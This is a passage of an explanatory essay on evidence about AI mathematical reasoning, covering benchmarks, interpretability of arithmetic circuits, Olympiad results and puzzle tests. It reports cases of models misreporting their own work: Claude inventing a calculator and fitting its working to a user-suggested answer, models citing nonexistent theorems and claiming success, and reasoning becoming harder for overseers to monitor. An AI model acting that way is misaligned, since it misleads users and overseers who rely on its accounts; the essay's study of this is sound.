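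Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was more hopeful. In a June 2023 essay, he described giving GPT-4 the opening pages of a new paper and getting back half a dozen questions that an expert might ask at a talk. He expected AI to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" by 2026, if it was used properly and combined with proof checkers, web search and algebra software.

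In September 2024 Tao tried OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It answered a vaguely worded question by finding the right known theorem, which earlier models had failed to do. On a harder problem in complex analysis, it reached a correct solution only after many hints, made some serious errors and did not come up with the main ideas. An essay in Asterisk quotes Tao as saying that this was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, (static simulation of a) graduate student". He compared earlier models to an actually incompetent student. The words in brackets, which readers often leave out, matter because o1, unlike a real student, did not learn from the advice. Tao thought that one or two more versions might reach the level of a competent student.

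Tao's forecast for 2026 was about right for the start of that year. In *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's own forum, Nicholson (2026) reports that in March Tao called AI "ready for primetime" in mathematics because it saved more time than it wasted. Tao still found the models more useful for searching the literature and testing approaches than for deep original ideas.

### School problems with a twist

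A month after Tao's trial of o1, six researchers, most of them at Apple, published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), the best-known experimental case for imitation. They started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems on which the best models scored about 95%. Since the problems were on the web, they might have been in a model's training data. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks and setting conditions to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the old ones. The researchers then tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples first.

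A further version added a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of those are smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

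The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

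Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason. The evidence from changing names and numbers in the test questions is weak. A model that gets 88 out of 100 questions right could easily have got 85 or 91 on a similar set, so a drop of a few points may be chance. The researchers conceded in an appendix that the drops are not significant under a statistical test that some critics prefer.

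Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran that part of the experiment on 20 of the models, using a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Microsoft's Phi-2, a small model, no longer did worse on the new questions when it wrote a short program to do the sums, which suggests that its trouble was arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found just two models whose drop they could explain only as the replaying of learned patterns.

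The irrelevant remarks are much better evidence, since a fall from 85% to 18% is too large to be luck. Seeing eight solved versions of the same question first, without the remark, did not help most models. Someone who understood the question would see that a small kiwi is still a kiwi, and in 2024 the tested models often did not use that fact. Children might also subtract the small kiwis, because school problems rarely include a number the pupil doesn't need, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any children. The critics were right about the models tested, but they had less reason to extend the conclusion to language models in general, because o1-preview, one of the first models with reasoning training, already lost far less accuracy than the small models.

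Newer models have given uneven results on the templates. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on questions with new names and numbers, and 94.3% when the questions also had an extra clause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% and 85.5%. Gemini 3 scored 26.4% on the shorter questions with its extended reasoning turned down, and 78.2% with it turned up. These scores can't reflect reasoning alone, since Claude did better on the harder version and GPT-4o had scored 94.9% on the easier one in 2024. Ni thinks GPT-5.4's lead may partly reflect how well it follows instructions. Neither Ni nor Długosz and colleagues repeated the test with irrelevant remarks.

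Ni also proposes a narrower and more testable notion of grounding for numbers. A model should represent 0.5, ½ and 50% as the same quantity, order quantities correctly, and do accurate arithmetic on numbers longer than those it trained on. Models that declared 9.11 greater than 9.9 failed the ordering requirement. Ni blames the way they split text into tokens, which makes the 11 and the 9 after the decimal point separate tokens. On this account, a model can be well grounded for some numbers and poorly grounded for others, so one error doesn't show that it lacks the concept of number altogether.

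### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Because the problems were new, a model could not have memorized the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may run programs as it works, and it submits a short piece of code that outputs the answer. A computer checks the answer, and nobody grades the reasoning. The answers are usually complicated, to make lucky guesses unlikely. A mathematician who wrote problems for a later, harder tier recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be a single exact number with at least about 20 digits.

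Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported the first scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2% of the problems, three OpenAI models solved 1%, and Grok-2 solved none. Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He thought that, in the near term, solving them would take either a true expert or someone like a graduate student in a related field working with an AI and algebra software. According to AI World, he expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years". Gowers said they looked harder than Olympiad problems, and that solving even one would be well beyond the AI of the day.

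In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Epoch said a verbal agreement ruled out training on this material, and that Epoch kept 50 problems back for independent tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had passed 25% in Epoch's own tests by September 2025, though GPT-5 came very close.

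Epoch had meanwhile added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. Epoch thought some of them might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The best score in 2025 was at first 6.3%. By May 2026 a Google system of cooperating AI agents had solved 23 of 48, as *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports. In June Epoch announced that 42% of all FrontierMath problems had contained errors. It corrected or removed them, which left 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4. On the corrected set Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On 12 September *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved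 the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, less than two years after Tao's estimate of "several years".

A model cannot get such scores by repeating answers it has seen, so FrontierMath rules out the crudest version of the parrot argument. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a model can reach a right answer for bad reasons. Epoch's researchers noticed at the start that a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer to one problem. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, written when scores were still around 30%, argues that many of the solved problems had turned out to need few ideas, and that outsiders who can't see the problems can't tell which ones did. It is harder to believe that a whole tier of problems designed by experts as research projects would need few ideas, but a correct number still doesn't show whether the model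 could have proved it. Epoch's newer benchmark, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, requires a proof. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

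## What researchers found inside the models, 2023 to 2026

Right answers alone rarely show whether a model memorized them, combined some rules of thumb or carried out a general method, but researchers can also look inside the network. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons, which output numbers. Researchers can record these numbers, change some of them and see what happens to the answer. Interpretability research tries to find out what these unlabeled numbers represent. This research has gone furthest with a tiny network that learned a single kind of sum.

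### Clock arithmetic

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 rather than 126. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. Training penalized wrong answers and large parameters. The second penalty, known as weight decay, favours simpler solutions.

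The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) traces the discovery to someone who forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday.

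Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation. An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 7 is a turn of 210°. Together they make 480°, which is one full turn and 120° more, and the hand points to 4. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two school formulas:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1)\times(-0.5) = -0.5$$

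$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = (-1)\times(-0.87) + 0\times(-0.5) = 0.87$$

These are the cosine and sine of 120°. The network never has to subtract 12, because angles repeat after a full turn.

The network chooses an answer by scoring every hour with the cosine of the angle between that hour and the result. Here 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1. The gap between 4 and its neighbours is small, and on a 113-hour clock it is much smaller, since the neighbours score 0.998. To widen the gap, the network uses several clocks that turn at different speeds. If a second 12-hour clock moves 150° per hour, 4 still scores 1 on it, but 3 and 5 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 4 a total of 2, while no other hour gets more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five clocks of different speeds.

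They tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output seriously hurt its performance, but keeping only those five cut its loss by 70%. Replacing the outputs of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines did not change its accuracy.

Once they knew what to look for, they could track how the method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized answers. The clock method formed between then and pass 9,400, but the network still did poorly on new sums. Its scores jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Someone testing the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it was only memorizing, although most of the method was already in place. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never got past memorizing.

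So training on examples can produce a general method that nobody supplied, which critics of "stochastic parrots" had given little reason to expect. It need not produce the same method every time. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one task.)

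Researchers can also overlook a method that a network is using. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime had turned multiplication into clock addition. Such networks had seemed to use a messy mixture of all possible frequencies, which the paper attributes to the wrong analytical tool. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so this equals 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7.

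### Rules of thumb and helices

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and what they learn is messy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with that component's output on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers carried out most of the arithmetic.

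Nikankin and colleagues identified a simple rule for 91% of those neurons. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others become active when the first number is even, or when the numbers fit some other pattern. Each neuron has a small effect, and the model gives the right answer, 158, because so many of them make it more likely. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

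They called this a "bag of heuristics", neither memorized answers nor a sound algorithm. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, it still had relevant rules, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right. In Pythia, another of the models, the rules built up gradually during training, and no cleaner method took over the way one had in the clock network.

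Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion about much the same models. They looked at how GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99, and found that a combination of nine quantities describes each number *a* well:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

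Positions on the circle with *T* = 10 repeat every ten numbers, so a number's position gives its last digit. The term *a* grows steadily and stretches each circle into a helix. On the *T* = 10 helix, 6, 16 and 26 lie directly above one another. To add 36 and 59 on the *T* = 10 circle, a model would add 0.6 of a turn and 0.9 of a turn. The total is 1.5 turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95.

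In GPT-J, layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two helices to the position where the model will write its answer. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this by giving the model a different sum, then inserting a helix built from their formula for the original number. This pushed the model towards the original answer almost as strongly as inserting the full internal state from the original sum (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale). They could not find the step that combines the two helices, though they suspect it uses the same cosine formulas as the clock network. The helix also fit less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or solving *x* − *a* = 0.

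The two accounts may be more compatible than they sound. A neuron that activates whenever a sum ends in 5 could be responding to one position on the ten-step circle, so the same mechanism might look like a bag of rules to someone studying neurons and like a clock to someone studying how the model represents numbers. Rules of thumb can even combine into an exact method. If one rule places the total within a range of ten numbers and another gives the last digit, only one answer is left. But the rules have to be reliable, and in these models they often weren't. GPT-J and Pythia got about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B got 2% wrong.

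### How Claude added 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published a set of case studies on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. The team had trained a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, made of "features" that respond to recognizable things, and used it to map which features influence which. Given 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once:

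```
about 36  +  about 60   →  near 92    ┐
                                      ├→  95
ends in 6 +  ends in 9  →  ends in 5  ┘
```

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They found no sign of these steps in the trace. The model had learned to describe addition from texts that explain the school method, and had developed its skill at adding separately.

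The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was also active in text without written sums. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a time that ended in 6. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model gave the year as 1998. Memorizing the reference would not explain this mistake, so the experiment is good evidence that the model was calculating the last digit.

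Claude's false account of its own adding shows that a model can explain a method correctly without having used it. People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the right, and gave its quality as the reason. In mathematics the mismatch matters less than it might seem, because a proof has to show that a result is true and doesn't have to record how anyone found it. "Carry the 1" is a sound justification of 95, however the model reached it. But the explanation is not evidence that Claude understands addition the way a schoolchild does.

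That explanation came after the answer, whereas reasoning models write their working first and can use it to reach the answer. The same case studies show that this kind of working can be accurate or misleading. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it finding the square root of 64, as its working implied. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator it did not have. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8, when it is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians). If the user suggested a different answer, the working changed to fit it. A referee therefore has to check even a convincing calculation in a model's proof, since the model may have chosen the numbers to reach a conclusion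 it had been given.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models understand some things. They start from the idea, which they take from Wittgenstein and others, that to understand something is to see connections, and distinguish three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers turned the feature up to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
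- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and keeps track of them as they change.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a list of facts with a compact rule that generates them all.

Their best evidence for the middle tier is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They withheld from training every game that began with a certain move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games. They could also read the positions of the discs from the model's internal numbers. A later study found that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. When researchers altered the representation of a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

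The findings on arithmetic fit some parts of the framework better than others. Claude's feature for 6 plus 9 is a fair example of the conceptual tier, because it connects a sum, a timetable of observations and a journal reference. Simple addition provides little evidence about the middle tier, because 36 + 59 has no changing state to track. A proof is closer to Othello, because the writer has to remember which assumptions hold in the current case and what is left to prove.

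Beckmann and Queloz give the clock network as their main case of principled understanding. The network has a rule that covers every sum, including those it never saw in training. A pocket calculator has such a rule too, and few people would say that it understands addition. The network does differ from a calculator in an important way, because it found its rule by itself. But it cannot explain the rule or use it on a clock with 114 hours, and someone who understood why rotation works could do both. The network therefore shows only a small part of what mathematicians mean by understanding a theorem.

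Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by distinguishing crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training and then keeps unchanged, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a new problem. Mathematical research depends heavily on fluid understanding. The clock circuit is an example of crystallized understanding, so it cannot show how a model might come up with an idea for a proof.

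Beckmann and Queloz also describe language models as a "motley mix" in which good circuits run alongside memorized facts and crude shortcuts. Studies of logical inference found a circuit that handles the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override that circuit. Models were less willing to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one of the same form about apples being fruit. This would be a serious weakness in mathematics, where how natural a step looks doesn't show whether it is valid. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that good performance alone is not enough reason to trust a model, because nobody can tell from outside which mechanism produced an answer. For a formal proof, though, the checker gives a reason to trust the result regardless of how the model found it.

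### From sums to proofs

Most of the mathematical evidence here concerns short sums, whereas a research proof can run for many pages, switch strategies and introduce new definitions. Even on short prompts, the Anthropic team got satisfying insight from its tracing method only about a quarter of the time, and the method did not show how the model selects which earlier words to use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of the same research, acknowledges that the method must improve before it can handle the thousands of words that reasoning models write.

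To study a proof in the same way, researchers might look for where a model that solves the chessboard puzzle represents the two colours. They could then alter the colour count inside the model and see whether its answer changes as the colouring argument predicts. They know what to look for in this case because people found the key idea long ago, but with a machine's proof that nobody has understood, they would have to search for an idea they could not yet describe.

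The leading teams have also turned away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who had worked out the clock network, and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team followed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

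The change came partly because models have begun to do more of their reasoning out of sight. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

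## From failed proofs to Olympiad gold, 2024 and 2025

Interpretability researchers cannot yet follow a model through a whole proof, but a mathematician can read the finished proof and look for mistakes. FrontierMath and the school word problems checked only a final answer, and a model can often guess an answer that it could not prove. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest school students, is a good example. It asks for which positive whole numbers *k* the expression

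$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

is a whole number for every positive *n*. For *n* = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Odd values of *k* fail, and even ones seem to work. Anyone who tries a few more values of *n* will see the same pattern and answer "all even numbers", which is correct. The case *n* = 2 does prove that odd numbers fail, because 2ᵏ + 2 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 whenever *k* is odd. But no amount of such calculation shows that even numbers work for every *n*, and that is most of the problem.

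### AlphaProof's silver medal

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialist system, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. The comparison with students favors the systems, because people first translated the problems into formal language and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. Still, Gowers,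 one of the two graders, called one non-obvious construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works. People usually write Lean proofs as a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays what is known so far and what remains to prove. A network with 3 billion parameters reads this display, suggests tactics, and estimates how far the proof is from finished. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and spends most of its time on the branches that look most promising.

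Suppose the goal is to prove that some prime number is larger than *n*. One useful tactic is

```
let p := minFac (n! + 1)
```

which gives the name *p* to the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*. Every number from 2 to *n* divides *n*!, so dividing *n*! + 1 by it leaves remainder 1. None of them can be *p*, so *p* is larger than *n*. Lean can check this reasoning, but the idea of looking at *n*! + 1 has to come from the network.

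AlphaProof's network first learned to predict mathematical text and code, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Most of its skill came from reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements, which a version of Google's Gemini had translated from a million problems written in ordinary language. A faulty translation did no harm, since it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. On the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof trained further during the contest on simpler or more general versions of each problem until it found a full proof.

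It is not obvious how much of AlphaProof's skill comes from its network and how much from brute-force search. Hubert and colleagues found that the final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 rounds of search, and that earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more search. So training had made the network better at selecting steps worth trying.

### Proof or bluff?

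No program like Lean could automatically check the proofs that language models wrote in ordinary English. The models already did very well on contests graded only on the final answer. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored 83.9% on the 2024 AIME, a USAMO qualifying contest with whole-number answers. That score put it in the top 2.5% of participants. On the 2025 USAMO, where students must write proofs, Grok 3 averaged 2 points out of 42.

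The USAMO score comes from *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), in which Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave the contest's six problems to eleven reasoning models. They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on the solutions. Each model tried every problem four times, with instructions to write a complete proof. The four graders had experience of Olympiads at national level or above, and two of them marked each proof independently. For most models, the graders did not know which one had written a proof.

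The table compares the scores out of 42 that human graders gave seven of the models with the scores that OpenAI's o3-mini gave them when Petrov and colleagues used it as a grader.

| Model | Human graders | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 |
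| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Only one of the 168 proofs written by the other seven models got full marks. The top four's scores may be slightly inflated, because three of those models came out after the problems were public.

The most common fault was bad logic. In one attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that a quantity was zero for a single value of an index, then treated it as zero for every value. Other proofs used unproved assumptions, and sometimes a model tried the same hopeless strategy in all four attempts. o3-mini often dismissed essential steps as "trivial". When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it cited theorems that do not seem to exist. The models rarely made mistakes in algebra, and they relied on it heavily. All nine correct solutions to the geometry problem were long calculations that used no geometric insight.

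Some of these habits probably come from training that rewards only final answers. Models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, which is enough to earn the reward on a question like Problem 5. On that problem, the model QwQ worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, then gave 2 as its final answer.

Petrov and colleagues noted that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models almost always reported success. The models also graded finished proofs poorly. Even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, o3-mini scored its own proofs about 22 times as high as human graders did. Bender and Gebru had warned of a similar problem in 2021, that readers would credit text in the right style with a meaning it lacks. But scores were already rising, from 2.0 points for DeepSeek's original R1 to 12.6 for its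 May update.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 a team at Apple, including some of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, argued that reasoning models have a more basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested them on puzzles whose size could be increased without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of *n* discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player has to move the *n* − 1 discs above it to the spare peg, and afterwards has to move them all again to put them back on top. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then

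$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

so *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs. From seven or eight discs on, every reasoning model's accuracy fell steeply and soon reached zero. Around the same point, the models began to write less working, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

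Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat that held three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, so Apple's team had marked models down for failing to solve puzzles with no solution. Lawsen also argued that the lists of moves were too long, since at about ten tokens a move, a 13-disc solution would exceed the 64,000-token limit. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models nearly always got it right, though there were few trials.

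The river-crossing objection was correct, and Apple's team dropped the impossible cases from a revised version. Output length explains much less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. Eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and with ten discs the first illegal move usually came within the first hundred or so moves. Writing the short program that solves the puzzle is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the program appears in many textbooks. In an independent test, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight discs. But it easily solved the river crossing for 100 pairs with a boat for four. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, still reports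 a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

A small error rate is enough to produce such a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish 31 moves in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and 1,023 moves about once in 29,000. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got round this by splitting a 20-disc puzzle into more than a million separate moves. For each move they asked a small model again and again, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and its wrong answers all agree (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

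$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, this method picks a wrong move about once in 96 million, so it has a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. Their system made every move correctly.

Few people would say that system understands the puzzle, since the researchers had divided it into steps beforehand. But a mathematician who fully understands the puzzle would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves. The Tower of Hanoi mainly tests accuracy over many steps. Accuracy matters in proofs too, because one false step can ruin an argument, but a prover can go back and fix the mistake, and an Olympiad proof seldom runs to more than a few pages.

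### Gold in July 2025

A month after Apple's paper, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that both scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model read the official problems and worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. Three former IMO medallists independently graded the model's proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. OpenAI also said it had used general-purpose methods rather than building a model for the contest,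 which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes as the most impressive part of the result.

Neither system solved the sixth problem, which is loosely related to the mutilated chessboard. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered.

The gold medals showed that the failures reported in *Proof or Bluff?* were a temporary weakness of that spring's models, and that a model could write a sound proof without Lean, a hand-made translation or three days of searching. Because the problems were new, the models could not have copied the solutions from their training data. The medals were therefore strong evidence against the idea that models only imitate the style of mathematics. They had no bearing on Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, or on Apple's narrower finding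 that models make mistakes in long, exact procedures.

Olympiad problems are also unlike research. A committee chooses them because it already knows a fairly short solution that uses school-level methods, and contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. Knowing that such a solution exists is a useful hint, since contestants can abandon any approach that becomes long or needs advanced theory. Researchers may spend years on a statement without knowing whether it is true, whether existing methods can prove it, or whether anyone will care. Models did not face many open problems of that sort until October 2025. In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei scored 42 out of 42, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

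### Artificial general cleverness

In December 2025, Tao wrote on the social network Mastodon that he doubted current AI tools could reach true artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. He meant an ability to solve many kinds of complex problems by somewhat improvised means, which might involve chance or brute force, be unreliable, or turn out to be tricks from the training data. Such means could still be very useful if strict checking filtered out the failures. Tao compared the result to a magic trick that loses its wonder once the audience learns how it works.

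AlphaProof, with its huge search and strict checker, fits this description well. So do the nine correct solutions to the USAMO geometry problem, which established the result by calculation and gave little idea why it was true. But human contestants also spend years learning tricks from old problems, so a solver who uses a familiar trick may still understand the solution. Looking ordinary once explained doesn't count against a method either. The clock network's method of adding by rotation, for example, is simple when laid out, and it is fully general.

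In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao contrasted AI tools with human collaborators. He said that when two mathematicians work on a problem together, they try an idea, see how it fails, adjust it, and gradually map out what works. He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high, higher than any person, but cannot grab a ledge partway up a cliff and jump again from there. He added that a model has forgotten everything by the next session.

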